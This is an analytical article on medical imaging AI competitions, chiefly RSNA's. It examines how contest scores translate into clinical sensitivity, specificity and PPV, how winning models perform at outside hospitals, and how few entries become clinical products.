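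Log loss makes ensembles especially attractive. If one model gives a diseased scan a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, their penalties are 0.11 and 4.61, which average 2.36. If the team averages the two probabilities first, the result is 0.455 and the penalty is 0.79. The penalty for the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate penalties.

A score difference of a few thousandths can be worth many places on a leaderboard, but a hospital may not notice it. Reina's full embolism entry had a log loss of 0.157, while a simpler version with one slice network and one transformer had 0.164 to 0.170. He recommends the simpler version for practical use.

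Shang and colleagues reported that one of their models beat the haemorrhage winner's ensemble of 20, with a log loss of 0.04368 against 0.04383 and about a twelfth of the computation per slice. However, they had trained it partly on their own ensemble's predictions for the contest's test scans. Without that step, its log loss was 0.0512, worse than fifth place. They also worked after the contest, when they could see private scores, so the result doesn't show that a single model would do as well as the winner's ensemble on new patients.

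Settings tuned to a contest's scoring formula are also hard to transfer to clinical use. The pneumothorax winner used three cut-offs, called a "triplet threshold". If too few pixels on a radiograph passed a strict probability cut-off, the program left the image blank. Otherwise it drew the outline using a looser one. These cut-offs suited the contest's strict scoring of healthy radiographs, but a doctor would need different ones.

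Reina trained the transformers directly on the contest's formula, including its weights. Eisenmann and colleagues analysed several habits together in their survey, and only taking the scoring measure into account when adjusting a model distinguished the best 30% of entries. They concluded that teams are largely fitting the measure instead of solving the medical problem. That seems too harsh where the measure matches the medical purpose.

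### What running-time limits changed

The embolism contest was the first in which RSNA made teams run their code in a shared environment, and RSNA says this rule led to simpler entries. Pan's entry still used 30 models, but only two of them processed every slice to find clots, compared with 15 slice models in the previous year's winning haemorrhage entry.

Reina reports that one full model took about four hours to score the test set, so only two could run in the nine hours allowed. Reina ran the best model on every exam, a second and a third on the half with the most uncertain predictions at that point, and a fourth on the most uncertain quarter. The hardest exams received up to four predictions, and the whole process took about as long as two and a quarter full runs. A hospital could use the same method to save computing time.

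The nine-slice search in the aneurysm entry also saves time. On 100 scans from outside the contest, it took 0.51 seconds per scan, while a 3D network that searched the whole volume took 6.44. At those speeds, finding the arteries in all 2,161 hidden test series would take 18 minutes instead of nearly four hours.

The limits apply only to scoring, so teams can train for as long as they like. Pan used four large graphics processors, and Reina's four slice networks took about 44 hours to train on one. Computing power may matter less than expected, since only a quarter of the participants Eisenmann and colleagues surveyed considered it a bottleneck. Nearly a third said they had too little time to develop their method, and most of those wanted a few more weeks.

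## How accurate the entries are in clinical terms

A contest score doesn't show how many sick patients a model would miss or how many healthy ones it would flag, which a hospital needs to know before using a winning entry. Getting those numbers requires choosing a threshold, applying it to the test scans and counting the mistakes. Only the organisers and researchers working with them can do this on a contest's private test set, because its labels stay secret. They have done it for three of RSNA's recent contests, and the results came out between one and two and a half years after each contest closed.

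### Mammography

In *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer*, Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025) tested 1,537 of the 1,687 entries on mammograms of 5,415 women from one American and one Australian site. Each breast counted as a separate exam, for a total of 10,830. In screening, a recall means calling a woman back for more tests, and an algorithm's recall rate is the share of exams it flags.

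| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 1,537 | 27.6% | 98.7% | 1.7% | 36.9% |
| Top-ranked entry | 48.6% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 64.6% |
| Top 3 combined | 60.7% | 98.8% | 2.4% | About 51% |
| Top 10 combined | 67.8% | 97.8% | 3.5% | About 39% |

The PPVs of the two combinations were calculated from the other figures. Those figures also imply that about 215 of the breasts had cancer. The top entry found about 105 of these cancers, missed about 110 and raised nearly 60 false alarms. Because there were so few cancers, its sensitivity has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points.

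The sensitivities are low partly because the contest's scoring formula, probabilistic F1, rewarded teams for flagging only fairly certain cases. The top model's 48.6% is the sensitivity a clinic would get by installing it as submitted. A lower threshold would find more cancers but also lead to more recalls.

Chen and colleagues combined entries by recalling a breast if any of them flagged it. The top ten combined missed 32% of the cancers, so none of the ten had flagged those cancers. One of these was an invasive cancer in a 69-year-old woman, a 6 mm mass with spiky edges that was visible in both views of the breast. All ten also flagged a patch of tiny calcium deposits in a 58-year-old woman, which a biopsy showed to be benign.

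Chen told RSNA that the team was surprised at how well the algorithms complemented each other. The algorithms found different cancers, but their misses overlapped a good deal. Three entries that each found 48.6% of the cancers would together find 86% if their misses were independent, but the top three found 61%. Recalling a breast whenever any entry flags it also works much like lowering a threshold. A fairer test would lower the top entry's threshold until it recalled 3.5% of breasts, as the combination did, and then compare the two sensitivities.

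The top three entries combined found 68.1% of the cancers at the Australian site and 52.0% at the American one. The odds ratio, which is the American odds of detection (52 to 48) divided by the Australian odds (68.1 to 31.9), was 0.51 (P = 0.02). They also found 68.0% of invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding breast tissue, and 43.8% of non-invasive ones (odds ratio 2.73, P = 0.001). Missing a non-invasive cancer is often less serious, because some never become dangerous, but the combined entries also missed almost a third of the invasive cancers.

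The gap between the sites is hard to explain. Both odds ratios match the raw percentages, so they don't seem to be adjusted for other differences between the groups. Performance also varied with the mammography machine's manufacturer, and the two sites may have used different machines or had different mixes of cancers.

RSNA's press release on the study describes the algorithms' performance as "excellent", which is fair for the top entry's specificity. The headline says that the models can "independently interpret" mammograms, but the top entry's sensitivity is too low for it to read them alone. The release also credits the algorithms with "increasing screening sensitivity". That increase came from using several algorithms instead of one, and the study did not test whether radiologists find more cancers with an algorithm's help. The release is not an independent assessment, because RSNA ran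 the contest and owns the journal that published the study, and the journal's editor is one of the researchers.

### The same entries where cancer is rarer

About 2% of the breasts in the test had cancer. Suppose that a clinic uses the entries where only 0.5% do, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 10,000 breasts, 50 then have cancer:

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | PPV |
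|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked entry | 24 | 26 | 50 | 33% |
| Top 3 combined | 30 | 20 | 119 | 20% |
| Top 10 combined | 34 | 16 | 219 | 13% |

The top entry's PPV falls from 64.6% to about 33%. This figure is sensitive to rounding in the specificity because false alarms are so rare. A specificity of 99.45% would give a PPV of 31%, and 99.55% would give 35%.

The table also shows that combining algorithms finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. Adding the second and third entries finds six more cancers and raises about 70 more false alarms, or 12 per extra cancer. Adding the next seven entries finds three or four more cancers and raises 100 more false alarms, or 28 per extra cancer. A screening programme might accept the combination of three entries but reject the combination of ten.

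The cancer rate per breast may be lower than 0.5%, because screening statistics are usually per woman. If five in 1,000 women have cancer, nearly always in one breast, about 0.25% of breasts have it. The top entry's PPV would then be about 20%.

An algorithm with a low PPV can still produce fewer false positives than radiologists. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compares a different algorithm with radiologists on the same exams. For women with non-dense breasts, both had a sensitivity of 77.8%. The algorithm's specificity was 96.1%, but its PPV was only 3.0% because it recalled 40 women per 1,000 exams to find 1.2 cancers. The radiologists recalled 136 women per 1,000 exams to find the same number of cancers, a PPV of 0.9%.

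### Neck fractures

Entries did much better in the 2022 contest on cervical spine fractures. *Performance of the Winning Algorithms of the RSNA 2022 Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Challenge* (Lee, Flanders and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean AUC of 0.96 for the eight winning entries, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94%. These figures are per patient, so an entry only had to detect whether there was a fracture anywhere in the neck.

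*Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Competition* (Hu, Patel and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for seven of the winners on the private test set, which had 362 patients with fractures and 427 without. The researchers, who included several of the winners, left out the runner-up because they could not reproduce its contest performance from the team's code and description.

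| Place and team | Fracture patients missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qishen | 44 | 14 | 87.8% | 96.7% |
| 3. Darragh | 52 | 15 | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| 4. Selim | 43 | 23 | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| 5. Speedrun | 58 | 20 | 84.0% | 95.3% |
| 6. Skecherz | 39 | 51 | 89.2% | 88.1% |
| 7. QWER | 37 | 32 | 89.8% | 92.5% |
| 8. Harshit | 51 | 16 | 85.9% | 96.3% |

The winner had the fewest false alarms, but the seventh-placed entry missed the fewest fractures. These counts depend on the thresholds, which Hu and colleagues set on the public test set by maximising Youden's J:

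J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but a hospital would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer broken necks. The thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.81, so an output of 0.6 counted as a fracture in four of the seven models. Anyone who installs one of these models has to set a threshold for that particular model.

Almost half of the contest patients had a fracture, which gave the seven entries a mean PPV of 93%. At a more realistic fracture rate of 4.2%, the same average sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 40%. Of 1,000 patients, 42 would have fractures, and a model would find 37 of them, miss five and raise 55 false alarms. Hu and colleagues measured a mean PPV of 35% on scans made without contrast dye at a Toronto trauma centre with the same fracture rate.

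The winning models were also less accurate on the fourth neck vertebra, C4, than on C2 or C7. Only 108 of the 1,444 fractures in the training data were at C4, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the public test set also had too few C4 fractures for teams to notice the problem. A patient-level score can hide such a weakness, because a model gets full credit for a patient with two broken vertebrae if it detects either one. *SpineMAE*, a 2026 paper on another fracture model, cites a test outside the contest in which sensitivity was 86% per patient but 58% per vertebra.

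A neuroradiologist's review of the Toronto scans is the most detailed source on typical errors. The models missed 135 fractures in 78 scans. The missed fractures were most often at the edges of the vertebral bodies (36) and in the bony projections at the sides (35) and back (17) of the vertebrae. Worn joints and thin bone often made the fractures harder to detect, so older patients were probably at a disadvantage.

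The neuroradiologist also reviewed 116 apparent false alarms that at least four of the seven models shared. In 43 of these scans, the models had responded to a blood vessel, usually one filled with contrast dye, which can look like a chip of bone. The contest had excluded scans with dye. Ten of the 116 showed real fractures that the reporting radiologists had missed, so the models were slightly more accurate than the original labels suggested.

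### Were the fracture winners better than earlier models?

Lee and colleagues write that the winners appear to outperform earlier models, whose highest AUC was 0.85. They also compare the winners' sensitivity of 88% with the 76% that BriefCase, a commercial product, reached in an external test. BriefCase had a higher specificity than the winners, at 97%. But the models were tested on different patients. The researchers who tested BriefCase also used MRI to find fractures, some of which may not be visible on CT, which would lower any CT model's sensitivity.

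Lee and colleagues combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is 90% for the winners and 81% for BriefCase. But F1 also rises with prevalence. If 46% of BriefCase's patients had had fractures, as in the contest, its sensitivity and specificity would have given an F1 of about 85%, so prevalence explains nearly half of the difference.

Sung, Chang and colleagues tested CINA-CSpine, a newer product sold by the French company Avicenna.AI, on 155 patients with acute fractures and 173 without (*Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, 2026). Company staff took part in the study. Sensitivity was 90.3% and specificity 91.9%, so J was 0.82, the same as the average for the seven contest winners.

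This does not show that the product and the contest entries are equally good. Sung and colleagues excluded patients with metal implants in the neck and a few whose scans the radiologists could not classify. They also counted vertebral compression fractures as negative, because the product is not meant to detect them.

The product draws a box around each suspected fracture, and 162 of its 192 boxes were correct. A radiologist can check a box much faster than a warning that there is a fracture somewhere in the neck. The fractures it missed, in 15 patients, were all subtle, with the bone displaced slightly or not at all.

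### Abdominal injuries

Hermans, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RSNA 2023 Abdominal Trauma AI Challenge*, give AUCs for the eight winners of the trauma contest. A rough conversion from AUC to missed injuries is possible. If the scores of injured and uninjured patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity at a specificity of 90% is:

sensitivity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The last column below applies this formula to the mean AUCs:

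| Injury | Mean AUC | Range among winners | Estimated sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, any grade | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 | 76% |
| Spleen, any grade | 0.91 | 0.87–0.93 | 73% |
| Kidney, any grade | 0.94 | 0.93–0.95 | 82% |
| Liver, high grade | 0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | 95% |
| Spleen, high grade | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 95% |
| Kidney, high grade | 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 95% |
| Bowel or mesentery | 0.85 | 0.74–0.93 | 57% |
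| Active bleeding | 0.85 | 0.79–0.89 | 57% |

Hermans and colleagues call the results strong, particularly for high-grade injuries. That description fits the severe organ injuries, but radiologists are also least likely to overlook these. A model would help more with bowel injuries, which can be small and hard to see. By the estimate above, the average winner would miss about four in ten bowel injuries and, at the dataset's rate of 3%, raise more than five false alarms for each one it found.

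The winners' AUCs for bowel injury ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, which correspond to estimated sensitivities of 36% and 79%. Even if the private test set had contained all 62 bowel injuries from the two test sets, the standard error of each AUC would be about 0.03, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a range of 0.19. Bowel injuries made up only part of the score, so a hospital that mainly wanted help with them would have to choose among the winners by these AUCs, not by rank.

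### Comparisons with radiologists

A fair comparison of radiologists and models tests both on the same scans, against the same reference labels. Colin Jacobs of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and colleagues did this with the three best models from Kaggle's 2017 lung cancer contest and 11 radiologists of varying experience. The models and radiologists all scored the same 300 low-dose CT scans on a continuous scale. Half the scans came from the contest and half from a separate collection. Of the 300 patients, 100 had cancer confirmed by pathology, and the other 200 had stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

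The radiologists had an average AUC of 0.917. In the journal's abstract, the models had AUCs of 0.877 (grt123), 0.902 (JWDH) and 0.900 (Aidence). Ridley's *Can AI help detect cancer on CT lung cancer screening exams?* gives slightly lower figures for JWDH and Aidence. Only grt123 was significantly worse than the radiologists (P = 0.02). The study could not rule out a small difference in either direction for the other two.

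Individual radiologists' AUCs ranged from 0.841 to 0.944, Ridley reports, so all three models did better than the weakest radiologist and worse than the strongest. This is good evidence that contest models can rank patients by cancer risk about as well as a typical radiologist. But the models gave only a number for each patient, not the location of the suspected cancer, and a radiologist also has to decide what should happen next. Jacobs and colleagues recommended further work on calibration and thresholds before clinical use. A third of the patients had cancer, far more than in a screening programme, so the study can't show how many false alarms to expect in screening.

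The comparisons behind the mammography claims are weaker because they use radiologists' usual performance rather than a panel's readings of the same 10,830 exams. RSNA's press release says the ten combined entries performed "close to" an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia, and the subheading on RSNA's news page says the combined algorithms approach "human-level accuracy".

Chen and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found, so the test left out cancers that the original radiologists had overlooked and that appeared months later. Screening programmes normally count such cancers as misses when they measure radiologists' sensitivity. Comparing 67.8% with a programme's published sensitivity therefore favours the algorithms, unless they would have found the overlooked cancers just as easily. The test also can't show whether an algorithm would catch cancers that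 radiologists miss, which is one of the main reasons to use one.

Other organisers planned from the start to compare algorithms with radiologists. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* describes the DREAM mammography contest of 2016–2017, which tested whether algorithms could match or beat radiologists. In one part, teams could use a woman's earlier mammograms and risk factors, which a radiologist would normally have too.

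Hu and colleagues conclude that the winning models do not match radiologists at detecting neck fractures, citing sensitivities of 88–93% and specificities of 96–99% for radiologists. These figures are also not directly comparable with the models' results, because they come from other studies with different patients. The conclusion is still plausible, since the models fell further behind on Toronto's ordinary emergency scans.

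Sung and colleagues compared their commercial product with radiologists on the same scans, but only on 25 where the first two radiologists had disagreed. The product was right on 15, one radiologist on 12 and the other on 13. Because the question was yes-or-no, one of the two radiologists had to be wrong on each scan, so the comparison is not a fair measure of their skill.

In August 2025 Chen told Allegretto, in *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*, that the team was already testing the leading mammography entries against commercial products on larger and more varied datasets. The researchers also wanted to compare the algorithms with radiologists on smaller sets of difficult cases with results from human readers, such as those of PERFORMS, a British scheme that checks how well radiologists read mammograms. Because such sets are deliberately difficult, they could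 show whether radiologists or algorithms read mammograms better, but a clinic would still need ordinary screening exams to estimate its recall rate and PPV.

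## Performance at other hospitals and use in clinical products

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the contest's scans, where scanners, patients and radiologists' habits can differ. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data. For nearly a quarter, the AUC fell by at least 0.10.

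The few contest entries that researchers have tested on scans from other hospitals have mostly kept a similar AUC or average error. Their false alarm rates and their results on unusual cases have worsened more.

### Pulmonary embolism in Dresden and the Netherlands

Hahlbohm and colleagues tested the clot-detecting parts of Ian Pan's 2020 embolism entry on chest CTs of 1,038 patients from the university hospital in Dresden, 511 of whom had an embolism. The AUC for detecting an embolism was 0.94, compared with the 0.89 that Pan had reported on the contest data. Specificity was 97% and sensitivity 80%, but sensitivity depended heavily on where the clot was:

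| Position of the clot | Patients | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central (main artery of a lung) | 136 | 0 | 100% |
| Lobar or segmental (larger branches) | 303 | 55 | 82% |
| Subsegmental only (small outer branches) | 72 | 45 | 38% |
| All | 511 | 100 | 80% |

The higher AUC doesn't show that the model reads Dresden's scans better than the contest's. If a share wᵢ of the diseased patients has a clot of type i, and AUCᵢ is the model's AUC for that type against clot-free scans, then:

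AUC = Σ wᵢ × AUCᵢ

Case mix alone could produce a difference as large as the one between 0.94 and 0.89. Suppose a model has AUCs of 0.99 for central clots, 0.95 for lobar or segmental ones and 0.75 for subsegmental ones (these three values are invented). With Dresden's mix of 27%, 59% and 14%, its overall AUC would be 0.93. At a hospital with a mix of 10%, 55% and 35%, it would be 0.88.

The model may also have been helped by the exclusion of patients with ambiguous radiology reports and by the use of 1 mm CT slices, thinner than the contest's 2 to 3 mm. Hahlbohm and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured sensitivity and specificity, which makes those two figures slightly too favourable. Still, there is no sign in the results that the model failed in a new country.

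Entrants in the contest had not been required to identify subsegmental clots as a separate category. When Hahlbohm and colleagues used the model's embolism score to pick out patients with these clots, the AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. But the comparison group included the 439 patients with larger clots, who should score higher. If they scored higher than patients with subsegmental clots in 90% of pairs, an AUC of 0.48 would imply an AUC of about 0.80 for subsegmental clots against clot-free scans. The model probably detects some sign of subsegmental clots, but at the usual threshold it missed 45 of 72. Doctors disagree about how much such small clots matter.

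Hahlbohm and colleagues also rechecked the model's 17 apparent false alarms. Five patients did have a clot that the first labelling had missed, and two cases remained unclear. In one false alarm, the model had mistaken a chest drain for an embolism.

In a Dutch study, *External validation of the RSNA 2020 pulmonary embolism detection challenge winning deep learning algorithm*, Langius-Wiffen and colleagues (2024) retrained Guanshuo Xu's winning algorithm on RSNA's data and tested it on consecutive patients with a suspected embolism at two hospitals. Hahlbohm and colleagues cite the study's results as AUCs of up to 0.96, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94%. Because Langius-Wiffen and colleagues retrained the algorithm, they tested Xu's method rather than the exact model that won.

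Hahlbohm and colleagues conclude that open-source algorithms are about as accurate as commercial ones, but the comparison is loose. In the tests they cite of one commercial product, made by Aidoc, sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97%, so the choice of patients seems to matter as much as the choice of software. Another cleared product reached 93.9%, but its testers counted patients with only subsegmental clots as healthy. If those patients were excluded, Pan's model would have a sensitivity of 87% in Dresden, still about 7 points lower.

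### Unselected emergency scans

The Dresden researchers picked their patients so that about half had an embolism. *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* (Salehinejad, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) instead used all 5,965 head CTs without contrast dye from the emergency department of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto in 2019. The researchers had trained their model on RSNA's haemorrhage data. Its design resembles those of the leading entries, but they do not present it as a challenge entry.

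| | Contest test set | Toronto | Toronto, with bleeds as common as in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 35.2% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| AUC | 98.4% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Sensitivity | 98.8% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| PPV | 96.5% | 66.3% | 89.3% |

The researchers calculated the last column by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the healthy scans. It shows that about seven points of the 30-point drop in PPV came from the model's lower accuracy in Toronto. The other 23 came from bleeds being rarer there, so a hospital could have predicted that part of the drop before installing the model.

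The model flagged 928 scans in a year, and 615 of them showed a bleed. The 313 false alarms averaged less than one a day, which the researchers consider a trivial addition to the workload. The model missed 59 bleeds, though a panel of neuroradiologists later judged 17 of these cases equivocal. It also found two bleeds that the original radiologists had missed.

Some of the false alarms in Toronto arose because the volunteers who labelled RSNA's scans had marked fluid left after brain surgery as haemorrhage, so the model did the same. The model also found only 7 of the 25 epidural bleeds there, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer covering. Its sensitivity for them was no better on the contest's own test set, at about 22%, and only 354 of the 21,784 training scans showed one. The model therefore had this weakness before it was tested in Toronto, and it was not apparent from the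 high overall AUC in either place.

St Michael's may not have been entirely new to the model, because some lists of the contest's sources include a hospital network in Toronto. However, Salehinejad and colleagues describe their scans as distinct from the training data. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Deep Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Non-Contrast Brain CT Scans*, a review, lists another model trained on RSNA's data. That model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% on 255 scans from a different local collection.

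The Toronto test of the neck fracture winners also used unselected emergency scans, 1,828 in all, including 521 with contrast dye, a type the contest had excluded. On these 521, Hu and colleagues measured sensitivities from 42.7% to 100% and specificities from 16.4% to 92.8% across the seven models. The model with the lowest specificity flagged more than four in five necks without fractures. On the contest's private test set, the seven models had been within six percentage points of each other in sensitivity and nine in specificity. Those results did not predict how much the models would differ on contrast scans, which they had not trained on.

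Suleman and colleagues describe a further test of a neck fracture network from the contest, on an older group of patients. Sensitivity stayed at about 85%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%. They rate the patient selection at high risk of bias because the testers picked 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. With 50 fracture-free patients, the margin of error on the specificity is about ±13 points, so chance can't explain the 24-point drop.

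Models from outside the contests have the same problem. Ridley's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?* (2021) reports that a neck fracture model found only a little over half of the fractures when researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison tested it on their own hospital's scans. RSNA held its neck fracture contest a year later.

### Two baselines for bone age

Researchers have tested two entries from the 2017 bone age contest on other children and reached different conclusions. Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2023) tested the winning model, from the Toronto start-up 16 Bit, in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*. Its average error was 6.9 months on 1,202 outside radiographs and 6.8 months on 1,425 of RSNA's validation images. They concluded that it generalised well.

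Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (*Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, 2023) tested the third-place entry on 714 radiographs from São Paulo. Its average error was 7.68 months, compared with 4.38 months in the contest, and they called this "considerably worse".

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. The winner's error on the contest's final test set must have been no higher than the third-placed entry's 4.38 months, so by Serpa's standard the winner also did much worse on other children. By Beheshtian's standard, an error of 7.68 months is only moderately high. Six radiologists set the reference ages in the final test set, and averaging their readings removes much of each reader's error. In São Paulo, one radiologist set each reference age, so part of the measured error is probably that radiologist's. Serpa and colleagues suggest this explanation,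 and also suggest that Brazilian children may differ from the American children in the training data.

Felipe Kitamura, who worked on the third-placed entry and the São Paulo study, recalled the local test in RSNA's August 2026 article on the challenges, which describes its results as favourable. That description is fair if it refers to the correlation between the model's bone ages and the radiologist's (0.97), but less so for the younger half of the children. The model tended to overestimate their bone age, with an average error of 8.4 months, compared with 6.4 months for the older half.

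Even when the average error is stable, individual errors can matter to a patient. Beheshtian and colleagues found that the winning model's error would have changed the diagnosis, for example from normal to delayed growth, for 194 of the 1,202 outside images (16%). The model also made larger errors for girls than for boys.

The same research group then rotated and flipped the radiographs, changed their brightness and contrast, inverted black and white, and lowered the resolution, all of which could easily happen in a hospital. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025), an entry in RSNA's online catalogue of AI systems, reports that many of these changes significantly increased the model's errors, including errors that would change a diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*, the group also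 added the marker that shows whether a hand is the left or the right. A radiologist would hardly notice most of these changes, or would simply turn the image round.

This kind of test needs no new patients, so contest organisers could run it on the winning entries. They could also put altered copies of scans in the hidden test set, which would give teams a reason to make their models less sensitive to such changes.

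### Few entries get a second test

The published tests cover only a few entries. The embolism contest had 784 teams, and Hahlbohm and colleagues mention outside tests of only the top two. The seven neck fracture models came from a contest with 883 teams.

Researchers choose to test entries that ranked high, came with working code and suit a question they already want to study. These entries may keep more of their performance at other hospitals than the rest would. But a high rank is partly luck, which won't repeat on new patients, so some decline is likely even at a similar hospital. Researchers may also be less inclined to publish a test in which an obscure model fails. The results are therefore good evidence that some winners work at other hospitals, but they don't give a failure rate for contest entries in general.

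Organisers can avoid much of this by planning the second test before the contest opens.

### PANDA: a contest with a planned second test

In the 2020 PANDA contest, also on Kaggle, teams wrote programs to grade prostate cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Pathologists sort these cancers into five groups by how abnormal the tissue looks, and the group helps doctors choose the treatment. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers registered the study's design in advance and collected two outside test sets that no team could see.

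The contest's 1,010 teams trained on 10,616 biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish centre, then received public scores on 393 more and final rankings on another 545. The organisers then invited all teams to apply for a second phase and chose 15 of the 33 that applied, based on their scores and descriptions of their methods. All 15 had finished in the top 30.

The organisers ran the 15 programs on two separate computer systems and checked that each program reproduced its contest score. This also showed that no team had changed its program after the deadline. They then ran the programs, without the teams' involvement, on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from Sweden.

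They measured agreement with specialist pathologists by quadratically weighted kappa. It works like ordinary kappa, except that each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so confusing group 1 with group 5 costs 16 times as much as being one group off. The table shows the average kappa of the 15 programs. Sensitivity and specificity for finding any cancer come from one representative program near the middle of the field:

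| | Contest's private test set | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 75.2% | 84.3% |

Bulten and colleagues conclude that the programs reached "pathologist-level performance". On 237 of the American biopsies, the programs' average kappa was 0.828 and that of 20 general pathologists was 0.820, which supports the conclusion for grading. However, the programs missed fewer cancers (1.9% on average, compared with 7.3% for the pathologists) and called more benign biopsies cancer (25% for the representative program, compared with 5% for a typical pathologist).

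The teams had set their thresholds using only European biopsies. Bulten and colleagues suggest adjusting each program with a sample of biopsies from the hospital where it will be used. This might reduce false alarms but lead to a few more missed cancers.

The American test is the stronger of the two. Six American and Canadian specialists set its reference grades. A single pathologist, who had also graded the Swedish training biopsies, graded the external Swedish ones, so a program that had learned that pathologist's grading habits would have had an advantage.

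PANDA's organisers still tested only 15 of 1,010 entries on outside data, but they had told all the teams beforehand how they would choose, and they chose before seeing any of the results. They also published the drop in specificity, which the contest leaderboard could not have shown. RSNA could do the same by asking a few hospitals for scans to be used only in a test after the deadline.

### DREAM and MammoScreen

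The organisers of the DREAM mammography contest of 2016–2017 also arranged a second test in another country. DREAM is a series of biomedical contests unconnected with RSNA's 2023 mammography contest. Without receiving the mammograms, teams submitted programs that trained and ran behind a firewall, first on data from Kaiser Permanente in Washington State. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reports that 31 teams reached the final evaluation and that the organisers ran the 20 best programs on 166,578 examinations from Sweden.

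The top entry had an AUC of 0.858 on the American data and 0.903 on the Swedish data. As in Dresden, the increase is probably due to differences in the patients. Swedish women went longer between screenings, which the organisers think made their cancers easier to detect. A larger share of their cancers was also invasive (87%, compared with 71% in the American test data).

No single program matched the radiologists. When the organisers set the top entry's threshold so that it found as many cancers as the American radiologists (85.9%), its specificity was 66.3%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. At those rates, the program would recall 337 of every 1,000 women without cancer, and the radiologists would recall 95.

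The order of the 20 programs by AUC was almost the same in both countries (a correlation of 0.98). The ranking was much more stable than leaderboards with tiny gaps between teams would suggest, because the entries in this contest differed widely in quality.

The organisers then combined eight leading programs with the radiologist's decision on each woman. On the American data, this raised specificity from 90.5% to 92.0% while detecting as many cancers overall. They estimate that it could cut the recall rate from 9.5% to 8%, sparing more than half a million American women a year unnecessary tests. But they calculated this from old records, and no radiologist saw the programs' output. In Sweden, where two radiologists read each mammogram, the combination did not improve on their joint decision.

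Hsu and colleagues tested the combination again in 2022, on screening mammograms from the University of California, Los Angeles. The programs alone had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.90 at Kaiser Permanente and 0.92 in Sweden. Adding them to the radiologist's decision no longer improved on the radiologist alone, so the main benefit found in the first test did not recur.

DREAM nevertheless has one of the clearest links between a contest and a product. In their survey of imaging competitions, Reinke and colleagues trace the cleared mammography product MammoScreen to DREAM. Therapixel, the Paris company that makes MammoScreen, had the most accurate network in the competitive phase. It had first trained that network on outside images with the tumours marked, so it already had data and expertise that the contest did not supply.

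### From winning entry to cleared product

The nearest equivalent from RSNA's contests is 16 Bit, a company founded by Alexander Bilbily and Mark Cicero, two physicians who had trained as radiologists. It was about 18 months old when Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Canadian company wins competition at RSNA* (2018) reported its victory in the bone age contest. Its bone age model soon became available free for research on a commercial platform, according to Imaging Technology News' *Bone Age AI Algorithm Offered Free for Research Use on EnvoyAI Platform* (2018). Santomartino and colleagues report that 16 Bit also offered a free version in a web browser, which later became a paid service called Physis. Their catalogue entry mentions no regulatory clearance.

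16 Bit does have an authorised product, Rho, but it does a different task from the contest model. It looks for signs of low bone density on ordinary X-rays taken for other reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *16 Bit gains FDA de novo marketing authorization* (2024). Canadian Healthcare Technology also reported 16 Bit's claim that Rho had screened more than 340,000 patients by August 2025. The contest may have helped the young company get noticed, but Rho's success is not evidence that the contest model works in a clinic. Even this kind of indirect link to a clinical product is hard to find for SIIM's contests.

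The best evidence that an RSNA contest has helped doctors is a randomised trial of a bone age model trained on the contest's images. The trial, which Serpa and colleagues cite, ran at several American centres and was published in 2021. Its investigators reported that radiologists assessed bone age more accurately with the model's help. A leaderboard cannot measure this benefit because it scores only the model's answers, not the radiologist's final answer after seeing them.

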